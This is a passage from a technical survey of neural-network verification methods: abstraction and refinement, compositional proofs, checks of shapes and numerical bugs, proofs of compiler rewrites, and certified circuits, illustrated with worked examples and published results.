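This is an over-approximation because, for any strip, t can take the value that ReLU(h2) would have had, but it can also take other values. At the strip (1, 0, 0) with t = 1, the reduced network gives y = 2, which breaks the property y ≤ 1.2. To check whether this violation is real, the verifier drops t and runs the original network on (1, 0, 0). The result is 1, so the counterexample is false. Since h2 is the only neuron missing, the verifier has to restore it, which brings back the full network and the case splits of the previous section.

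If x1 lies between 0 and 0.1, the reduced network is enough to prove y ≤ 1.2 without h2, because h1 is then at most 0.1 and y is at most 1.1.

### CNN-Abs

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply this idea to a whole layer at once. Their tool, CNN-Abs, builds the first reduced network as follows:

1. Find the deepest convolution or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it.
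2. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in that layer.
3. Delete the arrows into these neurons, so that each becomes an input that can take any value within its bounds.
4. Delete every hidden neuron that no longer has a path to the output.

This removes the convolutional part before the chosen layer and leaves a much smaller network, which CNN-Abs passes to an existing solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, CNN-Abs runs the original network on the counterexample's pixels, as in the example above. In the first round, the pixels have no effect on the reduced network's output, so if they violate the property in the original network, it is largely by luck.

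When a counterexample turns out to be false, CNN-Abs restores the neuron with the highest score, along with the earlier neurons it depends on. In a CNN, these earlier neurons form a cone, because each neuron depends on a small window of the layer before it, and that window depends on a slightly larger window in the layer before that. In a fully connected network, restoring one neuron would also restore nearly every neuron in the earlier layers.

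Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five ways to score neurons:

- *Centered* prefers neurons near the middle of the layer, since the edges of an image often matter less.
- *All Samples* uses the neuron's average value over the test set.
- *Sample Rank* uses its value on the image being verified.
- *Single Class* uses its average over test images of the same class as that image.
- *Majority Class Vote* computes an average for each class and favours neurons with a few large averages.

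Restoring neurons in the order given by the Single Class score solved 77 of 100 test queries, and each of the other four scores solved 75. Random order solved 73, so the choice of score hardly mattered.

#### Time saved and where it came from

The main experiment used three small CNNs, with 2,719, 4,564 and 4,636 neurons, that classify handwritten digits. Each of the 900 queries tested whether changes of up to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 per pixel could switch the prediction to the class with the second-highest score. A negative result establishes less than local robustness, because it rules out only one of the nine wrong classes. With a one-hour limit, CNN-Abs solved 573 queries, while Marabou, the solver it calls, solved 506 on its own. On queries that both solved, CNN-Abs took 15.7% less time on average.

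The answers came at these stages:

| Result | Before any reduced network | Whole layer free | Some neurons restored | Full network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 147 | 349 | 17 | 13 | 526 |
| Violated | 0 | 9 | 5 | 33 | 47 |

Only 22 of the 573 answers came from a partly restored network, which explains why the scores made so little difference. Usually, either the first reduced network was good enough or CNN-Abs had to go back to the original. For violated properties, it restored the full network in 33 of 47 cases, so the time spent on the reduced versions was wasted. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective.

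CNN-Abs also has a tighter relaxation for max pooling, which narrows the ranges of the free values. If a₁ lies between 0 and 1 and a₂ between 0 and 2, one of the new bounds is max(a₁, a₂) ≤ 1 + a₂/2. At a₁ = a₂ = 1, it gives 1.5, whereas the best combination of earlier bounds gives about 1.67. The comparison with Marabou doesn't show how much of the saving comes from this relaxation and how much from removing neurons.

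### Merging neurons

Another way to shrink a network is to replace two neurons with one. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, do this for properties of the form "the output is at most c". Merging neurons must never lower the output, so they first sort the neurons by whether increasing a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. If a neuron does both, through different outgoing weights, they split it into copies that share its incoming weights and divide up the outgoing ones. They also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, which gives four classes and up to four copies of each neuron.

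Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they belong to the same class. For neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each source and the sum of the two outgoing weights to each target. For neurons that lower the output, it takes the smaller incoming weight instead. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons per layer. If the solver finds a false counterexample, refinement splits off an original neuron whose value and weights differ a lot from those of the merged neuron.

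Both neurons of the three-pixel network raise y. Their incoming weights are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), so the merged neuron has the weights (1, 1, 0), and the network becomes

y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

This reaches 4, which is worse than the interval bound of 2. The negative weights disappear because the two filter positions cover different pixels. Merging any two positions of a filter likewise removes every negative weight that one window applies to a pixel outside the other. Merging therefore seems poorly suited to neighbouring positions in a convolution.

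Elboher and colleagues tested merging on the fully connected ACAS Xu networks. On 90 queries about the system's intended behaviour, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. On 900 robustness queries, it solved 805 with merging and 893 without, although with merging it was far faster on most of the queries it solved.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds an operation called freezing, which replaces a neuron that raises the output with its upper bound and a neuron that lowers it with its lower bound. Freezing ReLU(h2) gives y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1, which has the same maximum as the version with a free t. Their tool, NARv, starts with the neurons that have the smallest estimated values and picks whichever operation should lose less accuracy.

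They also found that, on ACAS Xu robustness queries, the earlier merging method's networks averaged 684 to 887 hidden neurons after it had restored the neurons it needed, compared with 300 in the originals. The method's initial copying had enlarged the networks, and merging did not remove enough neurons to offset the increase. NARv makes at most two copies of each neuron, and its final networks averaged 210 to 271. On a fully connected network that reads digits, NARv solved 20 of 25 queries with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. With changes of up to 0.02, both solved all 25, but NARv was slower because the queries were so easy that building a smaller network took more time than it saved.

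A property proved for a reduced network is guaranteed to hold for the full network only if the reduction is sound. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues note that verifiers that output a checkable proof don't yet support this kind of reduction, called abstraction. They propose proving separately that the smaller network satisfies the property and that the reduction is sound.

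### Dependencies between neurons

CNN-Abs keeps a range for each neuron it cuts loose, but not the relations between that neuron and others. Keeping even one relation can make refinement unnecessary. One of the inequalities that tightened the relaxation of the three-pixel network was ReLU(h2) ≤ x2. Adding the matching constraint t ≤ x2 to the reduced network gives

y ≤ ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 = max(x1, x2) ≤ 1,

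which proves the property without restoring h2.

A verifier can also learn dependencies from earlier searches, as *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) does for merged neurons. Suppose a merged neuron stands for v₁ and v₂, both of which raise the output, and the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists while the merged neuron is active. After refinement splits the neuron, no counterexample can have both v₁ and v₂ active, because the merged neuron would have been active for the same input and the smaller network's output would have been at least as high. The verifier can therefore record "v₁ or v₂ is inactive" and skip the case where both are active. This clause has the same form as those NeuralSAT learns, but it carries over from one network to the next.

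Merging the same neurons in a different order can produce a different network, so undoing the reduction steps in an arbitrary order may give a network that no longer over-approximates the original. Liu and colleagues keep a graph of which steps depend on which, and undo a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

### Cutting the graph at a layer

A verifier can also keep the whole network but work on one part at a time. If N₁ is the part before the cut and N₂ the part after it, the property follows from two smaller proofs:

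1. For every allowed input x, N₁(x) lies in a set A.
2. For every z in A, N₂(z) is an acceptable output.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the first proof guarantees A and the second assumes it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. The first proof fails if A is too small, and the second fails if A is too large.

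The first reduced network in CNN-Abs amounts to such a cut, with the bounds on the free neurons as A. When A is too loose, CNN-Abs restores neurons. CoVeNN, the tool from *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), tightens A instead. It is mainly meant to save GPU memory, since it never has to verify the whole network at once.

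CoVeNN cuts the computational graph where as few values as possible pass from one part to the next. A cut between two residual blocks passes a single set of feature maps, while a cut inside a block must also pass the shortcut's values. CoVeNN favors late cuts and the largest parts the underlying verifier can handle, since each extra cut can lose precision.

The tool then looks for a better A. In one of the paper's examples, two numbers cross the cut:

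1. Bound propagation gives the ranges [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. These are guaranteed, but too wide for the second proof.
2. A search over allowed inputs finds values in [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. The true ranges are at least this wide and probably a little wider.
3. CoVeNN guesses ranges in between, [−3, 3] and [−5, 5], and asks the verifier to prove them.
4. The verifier can't, but its bounds show how far the guess has to be loosened. The corrected ranges, [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], are guaranteed and narrow enough for the second proof.

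In a real network, CoVeNN does this for a limited number of neurons in each round, starting with those that have the widest ranges. With 64 neurons per round, it proved 83 of the 140 test properties, and with 128 it proved 95. With 256 it proved only 91 or 92, because checking so many guesses often used up the time.

#### Network sizes and results

The experiments used residual classifiers and autoencoders, which compress an image into fewer numbers and then rebuild it, all trained on small colour photographs. The classifiers were checked for local robustness, and the autoencoders for whether the rebuilt image stays close to the original when the input changes slightly. Each network had 20 properties, with a limit of one hour per property, and the experiments ran on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The last three columns show how many properties each method proved, using NeuralSAT as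 the underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parts | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
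| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

α,β-CROWN proved 11 properties alone and 59 inside CoVeNN. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the first two places in the 2025 competition, so these are strong baselines. But both often ran out of memory here, and a card with more memory would probably have narrowed the gap. On the 6-block ResNet, which fits in memory, CoVeNN left the network in one piece and proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT. The networks are deep but have few weights, with 706,000 in the largest.

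#### When the assumptions are too loose

CoVeNN left 45 of the 140 properties undecided. For 15 of the 20 properties on the deep autoencoder, it ran out of time while still refining. It also can't report violations, because when the second proof fails, the verifier may have found a bad value z in A that no allowed image produces. Duong and colleagues don't yet use such values to decide which ranges to tighten, though they plan to.

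More time doesn't always help, because CoVeNN's assumptions give a separate range for each value at the cut. If the three-pixel network is cut just before or just after the ReLUs, even the exact ranges allow y = 2, as intervals do. To prove y ≤ 1.2 across either cut, the assumption has to relate the two values, for example with r1 + r2 ≤ 1. In this network, that is already a bound on y, so proving the assumption is as hard as proving the property.

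## Checking the architecture independently of trained weights

The methods so far need trained weights, though some allow small changes to them. An engineer can also check an architecture before spending days on training, and the result applies to every model trained from it. Suppose the filter weights of the three-pixel network are unknown but lie between −2 and 2. Since the pixels lie between 0 and 1, h1 and h2 lie between −4 and 4, and y lies between 0 and 8. No weights in that range can make the output overflow. But the range also includes the weights (0, 0), for which y is 0 on every strip and the network detects nothing. Whatever a network learns is stored in its weights, so a check that covers all weights can't establish that the network has learned anything. It can find faults in the arrangement of the operations, such as a layer that receives an array of the wrong size or a logarithm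 that might receive zero.

### Tensor shapes

A tensor is an array with any number of axes, and its shape is the list of their lengths. Shape mistakes are common. Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations*, calculate that 14.1% of the buggy programs in an earlier collection had mismatched tensor shapes, and that 14.8% passed input data of the wrong shape to a layer.

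Weights don't affect shapes. A shape checker goes through the graph node by node and applies the earlier formula for the output width, (n + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1, where n is the input width. The formula holds for pooling windows as well as filters. For a small classifier of 32×32 images without padding, it gives:

| Operation | Stride | Calculation | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 convolution | 1 | (32 − 5)/1 + 1 | 28×28 |
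| 2×2 pooling | 2 | (28 − 2)/2 + 1 | 14×14 |
| 5×5 convolution, 16 filters | 1 | (14 − 5)/1 + 1 | 10×10 |
| 2×2 pooling | 2 | (10 − 2)/2 + 1 | 5×5 |

The last feature maps have 16 channels, so they contain 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 values. The dense (fully connected) layer that follows must have 400 weights per neuron. With 28×28 images, the same network's feature-map sizes become 24, 12, 8 and 4, and the dense layer receives only 256 values. The checker can report this mismatch without running the network.

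Images 33, 34 or 35 pixels wide also produce 5×5 maps because of the rounding. The shapes are compatible, so the checker reports no error, but the last one to three rows and columns of the image do not affect the network's output.

In a residual block, the checker also has to compare the shapes of the addition's two inputs. If the shortcut carries 14×14 maps and the other branch applies two 3×3 convolutions with a padding of 1, both inputs are 14×14. Without the padding, the second input shrinks to 10×10 and the addition fails.

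Deep-learning libraries detect most such mismatches when the program runs. However, they work out many shapes automatically, so the error message may point to a line far from the mistake, as Nikanjam and colleagues note. Some shape mistakes cause no error. Suppose a batch of 8 images, with 400 values each, reaches a layer that rearranges it into 4 rows of 800. The total is still 3,200 values, so the library accepts the operation, but each row now mixes two images.

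### NeuraLint's rewrite rules

NeuraLint, built by Nikanjam and colleagues, checks a training program's source code for shape errors and other faults. It uses a broader graph than the computational graph because it also includes the training procedure.

The "type graph" defines which kinds of nodes can exist and which arrows can connect them. The nodes include layers, labels, an optimiser and a loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). NeuraLint parses a program written with the TensorFlow or Keras library and builds a "host graph", which describes that program as an instance of the type graph.

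Each check is a rewrite rule with a pattern to look for, sometimes a negative condition, and a change to make. One rule finds redundant activations by looking for a convolutional or dense layer with two activations somewhere after it, and no other convolutional or dense layer on the path between them. Without this negative condition, the rule would match every ordinary sequence of convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU. Where the rule applies, it attaches a fault node to the layer. GROOVE, a general graph-rewriting tool, applies the rules until none matches, and NeuraLint then compiles a report from the fault nodes.

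There are 23 rules in four groups:

| Group | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and structure | 5 | The initial weights of a layer should not all be equal |
| Tensor shapes | 4 | A filter or pooling window must fit inside its input |
| Use of the library | 5 | The loss function must suit the last activation |
| Inefficient structure | 9 | The number of filters should grow as the feature maps shrink |

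#### A classifier for apples and oranges

One of the test programs is a CNN that distinguishes photographs of apples from photographs of oranges. It comes from Stack Overflow, where its developer had complained of low accuracy. Its three convolutional layers have 224 filters of size 11×11, 55 of size 5×5 and 13 of size 3×3. The last layer has two outputs and uses softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss function is binary cross-entropy.

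NeuraLint reports three problems. The number of filters falls from layer to layer when it should grow, the filters get smaller when they should grow or stay the same, and softmax is paired with a loss function other than categorical cross-entropy. Nikanjam and colleagues call the third problem a bug and the other two poor design choices.

The supposed bug is harmless in this program. Let the two outputs be p and 1 − p, and let the labels be t and 1 − t. For either output, binary cross-entropy is

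−t·log p − (1 − t)·log(1 − p),

so the average over both outputs is the same expression. Categorical cross-entropy gives this expression too. The two loss functions differ only when there are three or more classes, so the choice between them can't explain the low accuracy. Users of the site suggested pruning the network and changing the optimiser. None of NeuraLint's rules covers that advice, and Nikanjam and colleagues count the reported fault as missed. The developer never accepted an answer, so the actual cause is unknown.

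#### Errors and conventions

Some of the rules describe genuine errors, whatever the weights are. If a network has a single output, softmax divides a number by itself and always returns 1, so the network can't learn anything. A pooling window larger than its input can't produce a result.

The nine rules about inefficient structure are mostly conventions taken from successful CNNs, and good networks can break them. The residual networks of He and colleagues start with 7×7 filters and continue with 3×3 ones, and they shrink their feature maps mainly with stride-2 convolutions. This breaks the rule on filter sizes and the rule to prefer max pooling for shrinking feature maps. A warning from one of these rules is a reason to look at the design again, but the design may be fine.

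NeuraLint found 64 faults and design issues in 34 real programs, 26 from Stack Overflow and 8 from the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 64 problems, 31 were among the 44 that users or earlier studies had reported, a recall of 70.5%. Nobody had reported the other 33, and 29 of them are design issues. On the GitHub programs, which were more complex, NeuraLint found only 5 of 10 reported faults.

Nikanjam and colleagues selected programs with the kinds of fault that the rules address. By their count, such programs make up 51.7% of the buggy programs in the earlier collection, so recall across all kinds of fault would be much lower, perhaps around a third.

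They also report a precision of 100%, meaning no false alarms. Two of them checked each additional finding by hand. A finding counts as correct if the program breaks the rule, so 100% precision doesn't mean that fixing the program would improve it, as the loss function in the fruit classifier illustrates.

NeuraLint took about two seconds per program, so running it before training adds little time. It misses faults that depend on information available only at runtime, such as the size of images loaded from a file.

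### Ranges for the weights

A network whose shapes all match can still fail because of its arithmetic. Dividing by zero gives infinity or NaN ("not a number"), and later operations usually pass these values on until the output is useless. A 32-bit exponential overflows when its input exceeds about 88.7. Such failures may appear only after days of training, or only when a deployed network receives an unusual image.

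*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2020) presents DEBAR, a tool that looks for these failures before training. It uses interval arithmetic, as in bound propagation, but assigns intervals to the weights as well as the inputs. When it multiplies two intervals, the new bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. At every operation that can fail, such as a division, a logarithm or an exponential, it checks whether the interval includes an unsafe value. If it doesn't, the operation is safe for all inputs and weights in the given ranges.

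#### Boxes in an object detector

Intervals again cause difficulty because they don't record when quantities depend on the same variable. Zhang and colleagues adapt an example from object-detector code that divides 1 by the area of a box. The box extends from c − o to c + o along each axis, where the centre c lies between −1 and 1 and the offset o is half the width.

Let o lie between 1 and 2. The left edge, c − o, is then between −3 and 0, and the right edge, c + o, is between 0 and 3. Subtracting these intervals gives a width between 0 and 6, so a checker that uses only intervals cannot rule out a zero area and raises a false alarm. DEBAR also keeps linear relations between values, so it calculates the width as (c + o) − (c − o) = 2o, which lies between 2 and 4. The area is therefore at least 4. If o can be 0, the division can fail, and DEBAR correctly reports this.

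To save time, DEBAR stores one interval for a whole block of a tensor and splits the block only when its parts go through different operations. An analysis that stored a separate interval for every element failed to finish within 30 minutes on 33 of 57 architectures. DEBAR finished each of them in under three minutes.

Nine of these architectures had known numerical bugs, and DEBAR found all the bugs without a false alarm. On the other 48, which came from TensorFlow's collection of research models, it gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct and 230 (43%) were false. Zhang and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 93%, because they also count the many safe operations that DEBAR correctly did not flag.

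The results varied a lot between architectures. One architecture accounted for 202 of the 299 correct warnings. For an object detector based on a 50-layer residual network, 5 warnings were correct and 22 were false. About half of the false warnings came from operations that select elements by an index, because DEBAR can't determine in advance which elements they will select.

#### A softmax followed by a logarithm

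Li and colleagues, whose distinction between architecture and model appeared at the start, developed RANUM as a successor to DEBAR. One of their examples is a small classifier with two inputs and two outputs. It computes scores xW + b, applies softmax to get probabilities p, and takes log p and log(1 − p) for its loss. The inputs, weights and biases all lie between −10 and 10. RANUM passes these ranges through the graph:

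1. Each product of an input and a weight lies between −100 and 100, so the sum of two products lies between −200 and 200.
2. Adding the bias gives scores between −210 and 210.
3. Softmax gives probabilities between 0 and 1, including both ends.
4. 1 − p also lies between 0 and 1.
5. Both logarithms may receive 0, so RANUM flags both.

In exact arithmetic, softmax never returns 0. But for scores of 210 and −210, the smaller probability is about 10⁻¹⁸², which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 0.

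RANUM then tests whether the failure can occur. It finds weights ((5, −5), (−5, 5)), biases (0.9, −0.9) and an input (10, −10) that give scores of 100.9 and −100.9. After rounding, the probabilities are exactly 1 and 0. The correct label in this test is the first class, so the network's prediction is correct, but its loss contains 0·log 0, which a computer evaluates as NaN.

Training might never produce such weights, so RANUM also searches for a training example that would. In this case, the example has the input (5.635, −5.635) and moves the network from small starting weights to the ones above in a single training step.

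Finally, RANUM proposes a range to enforce as a fix. One proposal clips the inputs to between −1 and 1. With the stated ranges for weights and biases, this doesn't seem to be enough in 32-bit arithmetic, because scores of 30 and −30 are still possible. The larger probability then rounds to 1, and log(1 − p) receives 0. The other proposal avoids this problem by raising any logarithm input below 10⁻³⁸ to that value.

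#### Results on 79 known defects

Li and colleagues tested RANUM on 63 real architectures with 79 known defects. RANUM detected all 79, while DEBAR detected 48. The defects DEBAR missed were in programs written with the PyTorch library, which builds its graph while the program runs. The benchmark consists of programs already known to be faulty, so it measures missed defects better than false alarms.

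In all ten runs, RANUM found weights and an input that trigger the failure for each defect. It also found a suitable training example in 93% of runs. It found a fix for all 79 defects when it could restrict both weights and inputs, and for 37 when it could restrict only the inputs.

For 53 of the defects, Li and colleagues could compare RANUM's fixes with what the developers had done. They judged that 13 needed no fix, for example because the program always used the same safe weights or because a divisor was very unlikely to come close enough to zero to cause a failure. These 13 are still defects by RANUM's definition, which requires only that some allowed weights and input cause a failure. RANUM's fix was at least as good as the developers' in 37 of the other 40 cases.

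The guarantee also depends on the ranges assumed for inputs and weights. For a 50-layer residual network, Li and colleagues suggest pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1, because well-trained weights usually lie in that range. Zhang and colleagues mostly took the ranges from the functions that initialize the weights. Training can move weights outside these ranges, so an engineer should check the final weights against them, which takes very little time. Allowing any weight that the number format can represent would avoid this step but produce more false alarms.

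### Wrong results without NaN

An operation can also return an ordinary number that is wrong. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The calculation divides by the lengths of both vectors. To avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch 2.2.1 replaces any length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. For one vector of length 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, this changes the result from 0.910 to 0.840. An interval check for NaN and infinity would not detect this error.

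Sharmin and colleagues look for such errors by testing. For each of 61 functions known to be unstable, they compare its results with a more reliable calculation or another suitable reference, and train a small model on the inputs that succeeded and failed. This model, which they call a soft assertion, predicts whether the function's current input should go up or down to cause a failure. Their tool uses gradients to work out how to change the program's input so that the function's input moves in that direction, makes the change, and tries again.

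The tool found all 79 defects in RANUM's benchmark and 13 more in 15 programs from GitHub, one of which the developers had confirmed. In one case, a network that classifies brain scans predicted "no tumor" where it should have predicted "tumor". Unlike DEBAR and RANUM, the tool can't show that a program is free of such defects, because it reports only the failures it triggers.

The fault may also lie in the library itself. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) uses a language model to inspect PyTorch's source code, without running it, for places where parts of the library written in different programming languages treat tensors inconsistently. The study reports 31 real bugs. Checks on a network's graph can't find them because these checks assume that every operation follows its definition.

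### Proving a compiler's rewrites

Before a network runs, a compiler usually replaces parts of its graph with faster operations meant to compute the same function. If a replacement computes a different function, a property proved for the original graph may not hold for the compiled program.

A common rewrite merges batch normalisation into the convolution before it. Suppose a convolution with a single weight computes 2x + 1, and batch normalisation then uses a mean of 3, a variance of 4, a scale of 4 and a shift of 0. Leaving out the tiny constant ε, the result is

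4 · ((2x + 1) − 3)/√4 + 0 = 4x − 4.

One convolution with a weight of 4 and a bias of −4 can therefore replace both operations. The same algebra works with symbols in place of the numbers, so this rewrite is correct for all weights, provided the mean and variance are fixed. If a shortcut also uses the convolution's output, the compiler has to keep the original convolution for the shortcut.

Replacing the two layers with a single convolution is riskier when batch normalisation comes first. Suppose batch normalisation adds 1 to every pixel, and a convolution with the filter (1, 1) and zero padding follows. Away from the border, the output is the sum of two neighbouring pixels plus 2, so a convolution with the same filter and a bias of 2 gives the same result. At the left border, where the first pixel is x1, the original network adds the padding zero to x1 + 1 and gets x1 + 1, but the replacement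 gives x1 + 2. A test that covers only the middle of the image would miss this difference.

*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) automatically proves rewrites correct for tensors of any size and any number of axes. One of its examples shows why testing a few shapes isn't enough. One program takes the first half of every axis of a tensor, and another takes every second element along every axis. Both then zero the elements whose position is at least 1 on every axis, counting from 0. On a one-dimensional tensor, only the first element survives, so the programs agree. On a two-dimensional tensor, the rest of the first row and first column also survives, and these elements differ between the two programs.

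TensorRight treats the length of each axis as an unknown whole number and uses an SMT solver to check the rule. It also calculates, from the rule itself, a bound on the number of axes it has to check. Any counterexample above this bound can be reduced to a counterexample with one fewer axis, so proving the rule up to the bound proves it for every number of axes. A single case was enough for 110 of the rules it proved.

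Arora and colleagues applied TensorRight to the 175 rules of one simplification step in XLA, a compiler used with TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. They could express 121 of the rules and proved 115, 108 of them in less than a second each. For most rules that involve sums, including those for convolutions, the user has to supply a hint about which terms correspond. TensorRight can't express 29 rules that change a tensor's layout, for example by reshaping it. This limitation is relevant to CNNs because many of them reshape their last feature maps before a dense layer.

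One of the proved rules lets XLA remove a step that adds zeros around an image before a convolution, and increase the convolution's own padding instead. XLA did this only in simple cases. A comment in its code acknowledges that it skips the harder ones, where zeros also go between the pixels. Suppose the convolution inserts one zero between neighbouring inputs and has a left padding of 1, and the program has already added three zeros on the left. The merged padding is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, because each added zero now takes up two positions. Adding the two paddings would give 4. TensorRight proved a general version of the rule that handles these cases.

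These proofs treat values as exact numbers, so a proved rewrite can still change how a result is rounded. They also cover only the rules as Arora and colleagues wrote them in TensorRight's language, so a programmer could still make a mistake when implementing a correct rule in the compiler.

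## What subgraphs and graph statistics add

A CNN's architecture can pass every check before training, and the network can still learn something its designers didn't intend. To find out what a trained CNN has learned, researchers often look for a circuit, a subgraph that seems to produce one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Others calculate statistics of the whole graph, such as how densely its nodes connect, and ask whether these predict how well a network withstands attacks. Neither method proves anything by itself, but a verifier can check some of the resulting claims.

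### Finding a circuit

The search for a circuit usually begins with a set of images that share a concept. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for vision models that scores every channel on these images, for example by its average activation. The method keeps the highest-scoring fraction of channels in each layer and sets the others to zero. If the reduced network still recognises the images, the remaining channels form the circuit.

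This test covers only the images in the set. Anani and colleagues note that swapping a few of them for equivalent ones can produce a different circuit. Even with a fixed circuit, agreement on a few images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby images, as the three-pixel network shows.

For the strip (0.9, 0.5, 0.6), h1 is 0.4 and h2 is −0.1, so the network outputs 0.4. A circuit that contains only h1 computes ReLU(x1 − x2), which is also 0.4. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, h2 is at most 0.55 − 0.55 = 0, so ReLU(h2) is always 0 and the circuit matches the network exactly on every strip in the box.

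If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, h2 can reach 0.1, and the outputs of the network and the circuit can differ by that much. They still agree on seven eighths of the strips in this larger box, so comparing them on three random strips has a 67% chance of finding no difference. Further away, at (1, 1, 0), the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

### The network and its circuit in one graph

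Hadad and colleagues replace the comparison on samples with a proof. Write f for the network and f_C for the circuit, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values. The circuit is input-robust on a region X, with tolerance δ, if

|f_C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for all x in X.

This property involves two networks, while most verifiers accept only one. A "siamese" encoding solves this by copying the network, fixing the values outside the circuit in the copy, and feeding the same input to both. The original and the copy form a single computational graph with two sets of outputs, and the property limits the difference between those outputs. An existing, unmodified verifier (α,β-CROWN in the experiments) can handle this graph.

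The joined graph is harder to bound than the network alone. Suppose each input to the three-pixel network can take any value from 0 to 1. Both halves of the graph contain ReLU(h1), so the difference between the two copies is always 0. But bound propagation uses the upper line for one copy and the lower line for the other, so it can't prove that the difference is below 0.5. The verifier has to split h1 into cases to prove that the two copies are equal.

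#### Values for the rest of the network

Replacing the values outside a circuit is called patching. Zero is a common choice, but a network may never produce zeros there. Another choice is the average over many inputs. Over random strips, ReLU(h2) averages 1/6, so with this patch the circuit outputs 0.57 at (0.9, 0.5, 0.6). The network outputs 0.4 there, so the circuit, which was exact with zero patching, now has an error of 0.17.

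A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a fixed input x stays within δ of f(x) when the rest of the network takes the values it would have on any input z in a region Z. To check this, Hadad and colleagues run the full network on z and the circuit on x, and add arrows that copy the values outside the circuit from the first run to the second. A version with three branches checks input and patching robustness together.

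When x is (0.9, 0.5, 0.6) and z is within 0.05 of x, the copied value of ReLU(h2) is always 0, and the circuit containing only h1 passes with δ = 0. If z can be any strip, the copied value can be 1, which makes the output 1.4 instead of 0.4.

When Z is a small box around x, the components outside the circuit stay close to their normal values. The circuit can therefore leave out a component that is essential to the prediction.

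### Four kinds of minimality

A circuit that includes the whole network always matches the network's output, so a circuit is useful only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues give four increasingly strict definitions of a minimal circuit. Their example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components: v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x2. A circuit is faithful if it also computes x2.

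| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v1 to v6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

Hadad and colleagues give v1 to v5 as their example of a quasi-minimal set and state that it meets none of the stricter definitions. But removing any one of the five changes the output, so the set is also locally minimal. The full set of six is a better example because removing v6 does not change the output.

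#### The greedy search

The main algorithm removes components one at a time:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Go through the components from the last layer to the first.
3. For each one, ask the verifier whether the circuit would still be faithful without it. If the verifier proves that it would, remove the component.

On the box of radius 0.05 around (0.9, 0.5, 0.6), with δ = 0.1, the search removes h2. It keeps h1, because an empty circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs between 0.3 and 0.5. With δ = 0.5, it would remove h1 as well.

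One pass over the components takes one query per component. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of queries can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search takes only a logarithmic number of queries and guarantees quasi-minimality.

The greedy search can stop while some parts could still be removed together. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps all of them, although the first two cancel and could both be removed.

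This can't happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then finds a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that faithfulness defined as both input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any values that different parts of the network take on different inputs must also occur together on a single input.

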